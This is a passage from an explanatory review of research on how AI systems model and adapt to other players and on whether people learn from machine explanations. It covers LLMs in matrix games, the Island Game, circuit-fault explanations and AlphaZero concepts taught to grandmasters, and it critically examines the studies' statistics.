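| Counting program | 97.4% | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.86 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distilled 32B | 63.7% | 0.07 | 0.54 |

Llama 2 70B predicted the opponent's moves almost perfectly but did barely better than random play. Its own moves alone might have suggested that it had worked out the equilibrium strategy, which is to play rock, paper and scissors equally often. But against someone who always plays rock, that strategy scores on average one point less per round than always playing paper.

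Even with extra help, the language models had higher regret than the counting program had without it. Mixtral's regret rose to about 0.64 when the researchers gave it its own prediction before it moved. Llama 3 70B still had a regret of 0.24 when they told it what the opponent was about to play, and 0.15 when they also urged it to maximise its reward. Riemer and colleagues suspect that the language models had trouble reasoning over the long record of earlier rounds.

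The distilled DeepSeek model, which was trained to reason step by step, had the opposite problem. It beat the fixed opponent as well as the counting program did, but it often failed to predict that opponent when asked, so it is hard to treat its stated predictions as the basis for its moves. This resembles the finding that language models' internal estimates in games can be more accurate than the ones they state.

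The same model did much worse against some opponents that reacted to it. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Defecting always scores more in the current round, but both players do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. A tit-for-tat partner copies the other player's last choice, so defecting leaves that player worse off later. The model predicted this partner's choices 88.9% of the time but had a regret of 4.79 per round, compared with 0.25 for the counting program. This may be because the model kept defecting. The partner would then keep defecting too, which is easy to predict but bad for both players.

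The model didn't always do badly against opponents that reacted to its moves. In Battle of the Sexes, a game in which both players want to make the same choice but disagree about which one, it did better with a tit-for-tat partner than the counting program did.

### How much the matrix games prove

Some researchers would object that equilibrium play is the right goal, so a model shouldn't be penalised for it. Riemer and colleagues accept this when every player is a capable AI system, but not when a system deals with people, who often play imperfectly. They also acknowledge that people probably want a system to adapt to them when it cooperates with them but not when it competes against them.

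Another objection is that users sometimes need only a prediction. A chess coach might want a program to predict a pupil's mistakes but prefer to decide what to do about them without its help. Riemer and colleagues agree that such uses exist, but add that a recommended action would usually help even then.

The problem may also be too easy to fix. The success of the counting program suggests that training a model directly on these games would almost certainly remove it. But most language-model services don't retrain the model for each user. They rely on it to adapt from the conversation, which is the ability these experiments test.

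The age of the models is a more serious limitation. Llama 2 and Mixtral are several generations old, and there appear to be no published results for the leading models of 2026 on the same games. The distilled DeepSeek model could already beat an opponent that never changed its move, so current models very probably can too. A more useful test now would use opponents that change their habits or respond to the model's play. Researchers still distinguish between the two abilities, and *Agentic Large Language Models* has a section on the gap between them.

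### People who adapt to the AI

When a person works with a language model, the person can do some of the adapting. Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed data from 667 people who answered reasoning questions with and without AI help. Their statistical model estimated each person's ability alone and with AI separately, adjusting for question difficulty.

People who were better at working out and adapting to others' perspectives got better results with AI, but did no better when they worked alone. In Northeastern University's *Want to get better at using AI?*, Riedl gives examples from the conversations. Some participants asked the chatbot to help with "this question" without including it. Others said they were bad at maths and asked for an explanation suitable for a 12-year-old.

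The people in the study already differed in perspective-taking, so the result doesn't prove that training somebody in it would help. A general difference in intelligence or effort is a less likely explanation, because that should also have improved people's results when they worked alone. Riedl and Weidmann also found that the quality of the AI's answers varied with moment-to-moment changes in the same person's perspective-taking.

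The study adds to the evidence that a system's results alone don't determine how useful it is as a partner. Working alone, people answered about 56% of the questions correctly, GPT-4o 71%, and the small model Llama 3.1 8B 39%. Yet access to Llama improved people's performance by an estimated 23 percentage points, compared with 29 points for GPT-4o. *ChatBench*, a study of 7,336 conversations between people and two language models, also found that a model's accuracy alone did not predict how accurate people were when using it.

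In Riedl and Weidmann's study, the stronger model was still the better helper, unlike Leela in the chess experiments. A person can ask a chatbot for another explanation, but Maia couldn't send Leela a request for a simpler move. Riedl and Weidmann's study measured people's answers while the AI was available, so it doesn't show how well they would do after losing access to it.

### A model of a mind or a good statistical fit

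Programs can adapt successfully to another player without any apparent representation of that player's thinking. The counting program in the rock-paper-scissors experiment stores only past moves and rewards. Attuned learned to play with Maia by adjusting its network on team games, without a separate description of Maia's knowledge or goals.

Riemer and colleagues argue that researchers should define theory of mind by what a system can do, not how it does it. A system may predict another player perfectly while relying on something that only correlates with that player's real reason for acting. They also point out that, in reinforcement learning, methods without an explicit model can produce any behaviour that methods with one can. On this view, requiring a system to represent the other player's mind adds nothing to a test of adaptation.

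Representing an opponent's mind is most useful when circumstances change. Suppose one person plays rock half the time out of habit, and another does so because they believe their opponent likes scissors. A count of past moves gives the same prediction for both. If the second person then learns that the opponent actually prefers paper, they will probably switch to scissors, while the first will not change. A program that represents the belief can predict the switch at once, but one that only counts moves has to lose some rounds before it adjusts.

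*Collective Intelligence in Human-AI Teams* (Westby and Riedl, 2023) uses explicit models of what team members believe. Comparing human teams with the models revealed errors such as giving too little weight to useful but ambiguous information. After the first quarter of a team's messages, the method explained only about 8% of the variation in final performance, but this was a large improvement on earlier methods.

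A purely statistical system could also learn to predict the switch to scissors if its training included enough people whose beliefs had changed, so behaviour alone may never show whether a system represents a mind. A good statistical fit is enough for playing a fixed game against a familiar opponent. A teacher may need more, because learners can make the same blunder for different reasons, as Ana and Ben did.

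## Measuring whether people learn from a machine's explanation

To turn Michie's criterion into a measurement, researchers give two groups of people the same test and compare their average scores:

- C is the accuracy of people who studied only the examples.
- C_ex is the accuracy of people who studied the examples and the machine's explanation.

The difference between them is the explanatory effect:

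E_ex = C_ex − C

An explanation is beneficial if E_ex is above zero and harmful if E_ex is below zero. Suppose two groups both score 50% before a lesson. After the lesson, the group with examples alone scores 68% and the group with the explanation scores 70%. Someone who tested only the second group would see a gain of 20 points, but the explanatory effect is 2 points.

The test has to use new problems, and people take it "without further sight" of the explanation, as Muggleton and colleagues put it. Otherwise people might score well just by following written instructions.

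E_ex is an average for one group of people, so the same explanation can have a different effect on another group. Readers who already know the material have little left to gain. *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* found this pattern using language models in place of human readers. The weaker model, gpt-oss-120b, often gained more from a description than o3, which already found many of the moves. An explanation too hard for schoolchildren might suit the grandmasters whom researchers have taught some of AlphaZero's ideas. King expects that different scientists may likewise need different explanations of one discovery.

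### A family tree disguised as chemistry

Muggleton and colleagues gave the first demonstration in 2018, using an invented chemistry problem. Students had to work out from examples when a relation named "exothermic" held. The hidden rule connected grandparents to grandchildren, with unfamiliar names in place of "mother" and "father". The 43 students were studying cognitive science and had a good background in logic and the programming language Prolog.

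Of the 22 students who first tried to find the rule themselves, one succeeded. The other 21 averaged 1.76 correct answers out of 7. They then saw the rule that a program named Metagol had learned from the same examples, and averaged 5.24 on a similar test.

Practice could explain part of that rise, since these students took both tests. But another 21 students, who saw the rule without first trying to find it, averaged 4.33. The unaided students averaged 1.76, so the explanatory effect is about 37 percentage points. The 1.76 leaves out the student who found the rule, but including that student would raise it only to about 2.0.

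The effect is large, but the conditions were close to ideal. The rule was short and correct, the students could read Prolog, and almost nobody could find the rule alone.

In a companion experiment, 78 students read rules for family relations and tried to give each one a meaningful name. For the hardest rule, which defines an ancestor, students who named it correctly averaged 5.75 out of 7 on the questions, compared with 3.08 for those who named it wrongly. Recognising a familiar idea in a rule may make the rule easier to use, but using the rule successfully may also help people recognise the idea.

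### The Island Game

Game strategy is harder to teach than a fixed relation, because whether a move is good depends on what happens afterwards. Ai and four colleagues began with three trials using ordinary noughts and crosses, with undergraduates at Imperial College London, pupils at a German middle school, and people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. None showed a consistent effect. The researchers suspected that the adults knew the game too well to improve and that the pupils received more information than they could take in.

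They therefore disguised noughts and crosses as the Island Game, in which two players take turns occupying nine territories on three islands. Each territory has one or more resources, and a player wins by holding all three territories on an island or all three instances of a resource. The islands correspond to rows, and the resources correspond to columns and diagonals. Every position in one game has an exact counterpart in the other, but few people are likely to notice this.

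The explanations came from MIPlain, a program that learned rules for winning by playing. Its rules use the idea of a pair, which is two marks by the same player in a line whose third square is empty:

- To win in one move, complete a line.
- To win in two moves, make two pairs while the opponent has none.
- To win in three moves, make exactly one pair, so that the opponent has to block it, and then make two pairs.

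The researchers turned the rules into text and pictures with some manual adjustments, so the machine did not produce the explanations entirely by itself.

Everyone first learned the rules of the game and what a pair was. They then chose a move in 15 positions, five for each length of win. During training they saw nine more positions, chose between two moves in each, and learned which was right. The explanation group also saw why the right move worked and how the wrong one failed. Finally, everyone chose moves without help in the original 15 positions, now turned or flipped, so this was only a modest test of transfer.

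Ninety people took part online. To exclude those who already played very well or struggled with the interface, the researchers compared only the 58 whose first scores were close to the average, in two groups of 29.

For wins in two moves, both groups started at a similar level and the explanation group did better afterwards (p = 0.028). Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large in about 3% of such experiments. For wins in three moves, the groups again started level, but the explanation group got worse after training (p = 0.005). Explanations made no clear difference to wins in one move.

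The harmful result has the stronger evidence of the two. Because there are three kinds of question, a cautious analyst would want a p-value below about 0.017 for each, and only the fall on three-move wins meets that threshold. The comparison also leaves out many of the people who began badly, and a teacher would want to know how the explanations affected them.

A second sample came from a course at the University of Bamberg. After the same selection, it had two students who received no explanations and seven who did, which is too few to support any conclusion.

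The researchers also asked 30 of the online participants and all 13 students to describe the strategy behind some of their moves. They counted an answer as good if it correctly mentioned everything in the rule, in the right order. For wins in two moves, nine of 23 answers from students who had seen explanations were good, compared with one of nine from the other students. Online, good answers were rare both with explanations (two of 37) and without them (one of 33). Nobody in either sample gave a good answer for a win in three moves.

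People who could describe more of a rule generally chose better moves, so in this group a good description was a fair sign that someone could play the move. This is somewhat reassuring, given the language models that defined concepts correctly but failed to use them.

### Why a correct explanation can do harm

Every rule in the Island Game was correct, so false information can't explain why people got worse. Ai and colleagues propose a "cognitive window": the rule must be small enough for people to learn, and using it must take less effort than solving the problem without it.

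For the first limit, they treat a learner as someone who searches through all the rules that a given set of building blocks could make. If a rule has *n* lines, the number of possibilities is

m^n × p^((1 + j)n)

where *m* is the number of templates for a line, *p* is the number of basic ideas available, and *j* is the largest number of conditions in a line. In the Island Game there were four templates, two basic ideas (making a move and counting pairs) and at most two conditions per line. Each extra line therefore multiplies the possibilities by 32. There are about 1,000 possible rules with two lines, a million with four and 34 billion with seven.

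The rule for winning in three moves has seven lines once the rules it relies on are written out. The researchers estimated that the online participants could handle two lines and the students four. They predict that a rule longer than people can handle will do harm, because people take in only part of it. Someone who remembers only "make one pair" might do so at once, without checking whether two pairs can follow.

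The second limit depends on the effort of using a rule, which they measure by counting symbols. Suppose the top row of a noughts and crosses board is X, X, O, the middle row has only an X in the centre, and the bottom row has an O in each corner. The program writes a board as the letter b followed by nine marks, with e for an empty square, so a board costs 10. Finding a move then has three costs:

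- The question costs 12, with 1 for the word "move", 10 for the board and 1 for the unknown answer.
- The solution costs 21, with 1 for "move", 10 for the old board and 10 for the new one, in which X has completed the middle column.
- Confirming that the solution is valid costs 1.

The total is 12 + 21 + 1 = 34. A longer calculation adds up such numbers for every step. The researchers compare the total for a rule with the total for a basic program that can only move and recognise a win.

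| Length of win | Lines in the rule | Small enough to learn? | Less effort than the basic program? | Effect on the online group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One move | 1 | Yes | No | None clear |
| Two moves | 2 | Yes | Yes | Beneficial |
| Three moves | 7 | No | Yes | Harmful |

The rule for winning in one move is to look for a winning move, which people would have done anyway, so it saves them no effort. Counting pairs does save effort on wins in two moves, because a player who sees two pairs doesn't need to work through the opponent's replies.

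The window fits these results well, but the experiment doesn't test it independently, because the researchers used what the same participants wrote about their moves to estimate how many lines people could handle. Symbol counts are also a crude measure of human effort, because a person sees a noughts and crosses board at a glance and probably doesn't read it as ten separate symbols.

If a rule is too long to learn at once, a teacher can divide it into parts. In *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022) tested this with merge sort, a method of putting things in order. A person merges two ordered piles by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two front items. Repeating the merge with larger and larger piles eventually sorts everything.

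The participants, who had no programming background, arranged fruit by weight with a balance scale, and the researchers varied which skill they learned first. People understood more when they learned to merge before they learned to sort, and some rediscovered the strategy of dividing the problem and combining the parts. Those who also saw machine-learned explanations adapted their strategies in ways that performed better. An explanation of one skill can therefore help the learner with a later one, and a test given right after the first lesson would not measure that benefit.

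### Explanations written by language models

In the Island Game and merge sort studies, people had to write templates that turned the program's rules into readable text. Language models could do this automatically. In September 2025, Muggleton and colleagues tested whether the resulting explanations would teach people to find a fault in an electrical circuit.

Each circuit had one faulty component, and people had to choose the most useful first test. The best test splits the suspects as evenly as possible. If *p* is the share of suspects in the smaller group, the expected information from a test is

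−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

With eight suspects, a test that splits them four and four gives 1 bit of information, while a test that separates one from the other seven gives 0.54 bits. The researchers scored each choice from 0, for a test that gives no information, to 1, for the best test available.

A rule-learning program produced the strategy. Two language models that specialise in code then interpreted its rules, and a third model turned their interpretations into explanations in plain English. Three models scored these explanations. The researchers read the top-scoring quarter and chose explanations without technical errors.

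People trained only on circuits. The final test had five circuit problems, five about finding a blockage in water pipes and five about finding a number in an ordered list. The same halving strategy works for all three, so the last ten problems tested transfer. After exclusions, 144 people remained:

| Group | People | What they studied |
|---|---|---|
| Self-learning | 40 | Examples with feedback |
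| Language-model explanation | 62 | The same, plus the generated explanation |
| Expert explanation | 42 | The same, plus a short explanation by a person |

The groups did not differ significantly on circuits (p = 0.32), water pipes (p = 0.85) or lists (p = 0.41), but the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. By a standard calculation, groups of 40 and 62 give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.57 standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one.

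The researchers then looked separately at the 56 people who had done better on their first test problem. On circuits, those given the expert explanation clearly outperformed both other groups, by about one standard deviation. Those given the language-model explanation did no better than those given none. This suggests that short explanations can help people who are quick to grasp a new problem, but it needs testing in another experiment, because the groups averaged fewer than 20 people and the researchers tried several ways of dividing the participants. In the main analysis, even the expert explanations had no detectable benefit.

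The expert explained how to choose a test in 38 words, telling people to compare the sizes of the two groups and choose the test whose smaller group was largest. The generated explanation gave the same advice in more than 300 words. It also introduced four names for readers to remember in addition to the strategy: "Test Point Evaluator", "Circuit Divider", "Group Size Calculator" and "Optimal Test Finder". By the logic of the cognitive window, reading this may have taken more effort than working out the answer.

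### High ratings without learning

The model judges rated the language-model explanations higher. They also rated new explanations of the Island Game and merge sort above the handwritten templates from the earlier studies, although people had learned from some of those templates and nobody had tested the new versions on learners. One likely reason is that the judges' instructions listed depth, creativity and level of detail as criteria, and an explanation can score higher on all three by being longer.

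The judges also missed mistakes. One rejected explanation told people to count the components before and after each test point, which gives wrong answers in circuits with branches. The judges gave it scores of 8, 6 and 9. Other highly rated explanations ignored the structure of the circuit.

These models date from early 2025 or before, and no one appears to have published a repeat with current ones. A newer model would probably make fewer technical mistakes, and anyone can ask it for a 40-word answer. Researchers would still have to compare a judge's scores with the results of people who had read the explanations to find out whether the scores predict learning.

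Human ratings have a similar weakness. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) argue in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* that almost any explanation will please people more than none. They designed a chess experiment to test this, with up to ten practice puzzles and five test puzzles about forks and pins. After a mistake in practice, everyone saw the recommended move. One group saw only the move, a second also received an empty explanation, such as "This move is the most advantageous", and a third received a useful one, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn."

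The group with empty explanations is a valuable addition to Michie's comparison because people given an explanation might do better than people without one partly due to extra attention or encouragement. The empty text provides those without any chess content.

*Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) reports results for the same three kinds of explanation:

| Explanation | Average errors in practice | Average errors in the test |
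|---|---|---|
| None | 3.23 | 2.87 |
| Empty | 3.36 | 3.05 |
| Useful | 2.95 | 2.52 |

Compared with people who got no explanations, those who got useful ones made about 12% fewer errors in the test, and those who got empty ones made slightly more. Satisfaction with the practice section did not differ significantly between the groups, so a satisfaction survey would have been a poor guide to which explanations taught people more.

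### Working alone after working with a model

People can also appear to learn while an AI system helps them and then do worse without it. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 585 people solved fraction problems, 308 of them with AI help. The help improved their results while they had it, but after it was removed, they solved 71% of the last three problems, a lower share than the people who had worked alone throughout.

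The amount of help people use may affect how much they learn. In *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development*, Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026) gave 132 people puzzles that involved using clues to put six objects in order. Everyone worked alone for at least eight minutes, then for 20 minutes with or without optional help, and then alone again. Each request revealed the correct position of one object for some people and three for others.

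The 24 heaviest users asked for help on more than 40% of the puzzles. In the last stage they placed 4.15 objects correctly on average and took 116 seconds per puzzle. People who had started at the same level but never used help placed 4.99 correctly in 78 seconds. Light users did about as well as similar people who never used help.

People who are struggling have more reason to ask for help, so heavy use may be partly a symptom of doing badly. Comparing the randomly assigned groups is fairer, and the results are weaker. People who could reveal three positions did better than the control group while they had the help and about the same afterwards. Those who could reveal only one did somewhat worse afterwards, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.08). Wu and colleagues tested help that gives away part of an answer, not an explanation of how to find it.

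People can still learn a strategy from a machine that doesn't explain it, as the Go professionals did. In *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2025), people learned a task by observing earlier players, and some groups had machines among their first players. The machines had discovered a strategy of accepting losses to earn more overall. People in those groups earned more than people in all-human groups, even in the fourth generation, whose members had no direct contact with the machines.

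Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Know More Than They Can Explain*, tested what people learn from a conversation with a language model. In the first phase, 118 people discussed with a model how to solve a problem. In the second, they had to carry out a solution on their own. Even a model that could solve the problem could not do the work for them in this phase, so they had to have understood the plan.

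Models with higher benchmark scores generally led to better results, with some clear exceptions. Shi and colleagues conclude that passing on knowledge is a separate ability that developers need to train for. This agrees with the chess experiments in which Leela was a worse partner for a weak player than programs that lost to it.

The design is stricter than measuring people's answers while the model is available. But people worked on a problem they had just discussed, so their success doesn't show that they would do better on a different one. To measure the effect of the explanations, researchers would also need to give people a new problem afterwards and compare them with others who had studied worked examples without a model.

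### Learning from an AI and learning about it

People who work with an AI system repeatedly can improve by learning to do the task better themselves or by learning when to trust the system. Suppose someone estimates that a house will sell for $300,000 and a model predicts $340,000. If the model is usually closer, the person should move most of the way towards its figure. Someone who learns to do this will make better estimates without learning anything about houses, and will lose the benefit once they no longer have the model.

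*Learning in Human-AI Collaboration* (Jiang, Argote and Singh, 2025) reports an experiment in which 288 people predicted house prices. Some worked with a transparent model, whose decision rules they could see, and others with a black box. Transparent models, especially those that used few factors, helped people improve their own later predictions. Black boxes and more complex transparent models did more to stop people from giving the model's advice too little weight.

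The design that gave the best joint performance depended on the person's skill. People who were poor at the task did best with a transparent model of moderate complexity. Skilled people did best with a black box, since they had less to learn about house prices and were more inclined to ignore good advice. A study that measures only joint performance could therefore favour a system that teaches its users very little, so Michie's criterion should be tested only on the predictions people make alone.

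Explanations can also help people learn about a system, but perhaps only if they are accurate. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) varied the correctness of explanations of an AI's decisions from 55% to 100%. Over 20 practice rounds with feedback, only people given fully correct explanations became better than chance at predicting the AI's decisions, and 85% correctness was not enough. This analysis was exploratory, and its percentages are not comparable with the error rates for chess commentary, but the result is a reason not to assume that a small share of false claims is harmless.

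Feedback on results also seems to matter. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed 74 studies, comparing how well people and AI did together with how well the better of the two did alone. Explanations were associated with better joint results in studies where people were also told whether their decisions had been right, and with worse results in studies where they were not. The studies differed in many other ways, so feedback may not be the cause. But people who never see the outcome have little chance to discover that a convincing explanation was wrong.

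An explanation may also teach more if it addresses what the person was going to do. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) compared two kinds of explanation in an experiment with 628 people. One kind justified the AI's choice, while the other, contrastive kind explained how that choice differed from the one a person would probably have made. The contrastive explanations improved people's own decisions more, with no loss of accuracy while they had the AI's help.

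In the Légal position, for example, comparing the capture on e5 with castling would help a player who was about to castle. To write such an explanation, a system has to predict the move the player would otherwise have made. If the prediction is wrong, the explanation will address a mistake the player was not going to make.

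## Teaching grandmasters ideas taken from AlphaZero

The rules in the Island Game and the circuit problems were simple enough that researchers understood them before teaching them. AlphaZero may have learned chess ideas that nobody understands yet, because it became stronger than any person without seeing a human game. Researchers at DeepMind and the University of Oxford looked for such ideas inside its neural network and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players. All four did better on new positions afterwards, but the study was small and had no comparison group.

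### Human concepts in AlphaZero's network

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, first tested whether the network contained concepts that people already use. As a position passes through the network, each layer turns it into a long list of numbers, known as activations. A linear probe tries to recover a human concept from this list by giving each number a weight and adding up the results:

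estimate = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ + b

The z's are the layer's activations, the w's are the probe's weights and b is a constant. McGrath and colleagues fitted the probe's weights to up to 100,000 positions from human games, left AlphaZero's network unchanged, and tested each probe on other positions.

They tried 116 concepts of their own, such as whether a player still has both bishops, and handwritten terms from Stockfish 8's evaluation, such as king safety. The Stockfish terms are convenient because each has a name. Stockfish's developers removed the handwritten evaluation entirely in 2023, as *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) explains, so researchers who want named terms still use the old version.

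The probes recovered many of these concepts well from the trained network but poorly from the raw position or from a network with random settings. AlphaZero had therefore learned to compute something closely related to them. For many concepts, the probes' accuracy stayed low for about the first 32,000 of one million training steps, then rose quickly.

Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the researchers, studied games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training before seeing the other results. He judged that the version at 32,000 training steps had a solid grasp of what the pieces are worth, which the version at 16,000 lacked, and that the next versions improved mainly in king safety. Those concepts began to predict AlphaZero's evaluations in roughly the same order.

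A successful probe shows that a network contains information about a concept, but not that the network uses it. For example, probes could recover Stockfish's "imbalance" term, which concerns combinations of pieces, from AlphaZero's early layers but not from the last layer before the network splits to choose moves and score positions. The term contributed almost nothing to predictions of AlphaZero's evaluation. McGrath and colleagues also studied the network without its search, so their results don't fully explain the moves AlphaZero plays.

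Probes can only find concepts that researchers already have in mind. Much of the activity in AlphaZero's later layers remained unexplained. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found a similar pattern in a transformer of grandmaster strength. Probes for human concepts were up to 85% accurate in its early layers but only 50% to 65% accurate in deeper ones. The deeper layers may contain unfamiliar chess ideas, or they may mostly turn familiar ones into a move.

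### Finding a concept that has no name

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to look for unfamiliar concepts. The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), defines a concept as a "unit of knowledge" and represents it as a vector, a list with one number for each activation in a layer.

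The researchers began with positions from AlphaZero's games in which two versions of the program, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. The two versions are fairly close in strength, so the differences between them are probably subtle and learned late in training.

In each position, AlphaZero's search produces a line that it chooses and others that it rejects. Schut and colleagues looked for a vector *v* that scores the chosen line at least as high as the rejected line at every step:

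minimise ‖v‖₁

subject to v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ for every step t up to T

The parts of this problem have the following meanings:

- ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of the numbers in *v*, ignoring minus signs. Making it small pushes most of them to zero, so the concept depends on as few activations as possible.
- zₜ⁺ and zₜ⁻ are the activations after *t* moves of the chosen and rejected lines.
- The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding up the results, as a probe does.
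- T is the length of the lines.

Suppose a layer had only three activations (the real layers have up to 16,384) and the lines were two moves long. After one move, the chosen line gives (2, 5, 1) and the rejected line gives (2, 3, 4). After two moves, they give (3, 6, 1) and (3, 4, 1). The vector (0, 0.5, 0) scores the chosen line at 2.5 against 1.5 after the first move, and at 3 against 2 after the second. It separates the lines by 1 each time using only one activation, and no vector with a smaller sum of absolute values can do this. A vector of zeros would satisfy the inequality as written, so a practical version has to require some minimum gap.

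A single pair of lines could differ in many irrelevant ways, so Schut and colleagues added rejected lines that branched off from the chosen one at later moves, which gave *v* more conditions to meet. They also reversed the inequality to find plans meant to prevent something, and left out pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally.

The researchers can then use the vector to find more examples of the concept, which they call prototypes. A new position qualifies if AlphaZero's chosen line there also scores at least as high on the vector as a rejected line throughout. In one prototype, most players would capture on h5 with a rook to continue attacking the black king. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to c1 and slowly regroups on the other side of the board, which is the only way to keep White's advantage.

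### Filters for teachable and new ideas

The optimisation produced many vectors, some of which represented familiar ideas or applied to only one position. Schut and colleagues first kept only those that they could teach to a version of AlphaZero from earlier in its training. For each concept, they chose the latest version that agreed with the finished network's first choice in less than 20% of the prototypes. They trained this student to copy the finished network's move probabilities on some prototypes and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.

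Copying a stronger player might help a student whichever positions are used, so the researchers trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Those students improved much less. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, a student reached a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 training steps by self-play. But the students trained on prototypes also improved more on random positions, so some of what they learned was probably useful well beyond the concept being taught.

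The next filter was meant to remove ideas that people already use. Schut and colleagues ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from human grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network and counted the independent directions in each set of activations. In one late layer, they found 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human games, which suggests that AlphaZero's games contain some patterns missing from human ones.

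To score a single concept, they tried to rebuild its vector from *k* of the directions found in each set of games:

novelty = error using directions from human games − error using directions from AlphaZero's games

They kept a concept only if this score was positive for every value of *k* they tried. The filter removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the teachability test. Together, the two filters would leave about 17 or 18 of every 1,000 concepts.

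Human games show only part of what people know. A grandmaster may understand an idea but seldom get a chance to use it, or may avoid it because calculating the follow-up at the board is too risky. A positive novelty score is therefore only indirect evidence that an idea is new to people.

### The grandmasters' results

A post on Lichess, *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, names the four participants as Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. All four hold or have held a world championship title. The published scores are anonymous.

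The study had three phases. Each grandmaster first tried to solve four puzzles on each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's preferred lines. Finally, they tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Schut and colleagues randomly chose which puzzles to use in the first and last phases. They did not name the concepts or tell the grandmasters which puzzles shared a concept.

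The grandmasters worked at home. They had two hours for each test, or about ten minutes per puzzle for someone with 12 puzzles, and one hour for the solutions.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

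The last row is calculated from the others. The 2023 preprint gives only percentages, and its 44% for the fourth grandmaster's second test corresponds to 7 of 16 puzzles. The journal version lists 7 of 15 but still reports a rise of 6 percentage points, which would be right for 16 puzzles. With 15, the rise is about 9 points. The difference hardly affects the overall result.

The first grandmaster accounts for five of the 11 extra solutions. Without that player, the total rises from 13 of 40 (33%) to 19 of 39 (49%).

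### A concept that one grandmaster partly learned

One concept involves quiet moves that improve White's pieces and prepare an unusual sacrifice several moves later. The grandmaster who studied it solved none of the first four puzzles, then saw the solutions and solved two of four new ones.

In one of the first four puzzles, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero moves the bishop to g5 instead. Black attacks it by pushing a pawn to h6, and the bishop retreats to e3. The detour helps White because the pawn on h6 makes Black's king easier to attack. In one continuation, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position, while the same sacrifice would lose if the pawn were still on h7.

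In another puzzle, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move, Qd2. It later pushes a pawn to b4, in front of its own king, and sacrifices it to open lines. The grandmaster called Qd2 useful but the plan with b4 "not natural".

What these two positions have in common is hard to put into words, and Schut and colleagues admit that the common idea is not immediately clear. They describe the concept as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses to achieve longer-term and defensive aims, which could apply to a great deal of good chess. A grandmaster may have learned something from the examples that neither the player nor the researchers could state, but the examples also may not share a single idea.

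Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. The five concepts without improvement may still be teachable, because each test had only four puzzles, and one harder puzzle could turn a small gain into no change.

### Chance, practice and the meaning of "correct"

If a player solved 40% of such puzzles on average and learned nothing between two tests of 12, the difference between the two scores would still have a standard deviation of about 2.4 puzzles. The third grandmaster gained two puzzles and the fourth gained one, so chance could easily explain either gain. Only the first grandmaster's gain of five is large by this standard.

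Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would make chance a very unlikely explanation. But eight gains, three ties and two falls can't produce a standard error that small. Because each change is a whole number of puzzles, the smallest possible standard error is about 0.32. A standard test using 0.32 gives a p-value of about 0.02, and a simpler test that only counts eight gains against two falls gives about 0.11. The evidence favours a real improvement, but much less strongly than the published figures suggest.

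A real improvement could also have come from something other than the concepts. The researchers had selected positions in which a slightly weaker AlphaZero preferred a different move, so the natural move was probably often wrong. A grandmaster who had just seen a dozen surprising solutions might have started to distrust obvious moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but argue that players this experienced already look for hidden ideas routinely. That is plausible, although the first grandmaster's score of 0 out of 12 suggests that this habit was not enough.

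Some of the student networks studied random positions from AlphaZero's games as a comparison. The grandmasters had no such comparison, so the study can't measure an explanatory effect. A comparison would not have required more grandmasters, because each could have studied the solutions for half of their concepts and then taken a test on all of them. A larger gain on the concepts they had studied would be good evidence that they had learned those ideas.

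The scoring is another problem. A grandmaster had to choose AlphaZero's move to be marked correct, and according to the preprint, the right move with the wrong reasoning counted as a failure. This guards against lucky guesses, but it makes the score depend partly on the researchers' judgement of the reasoning.

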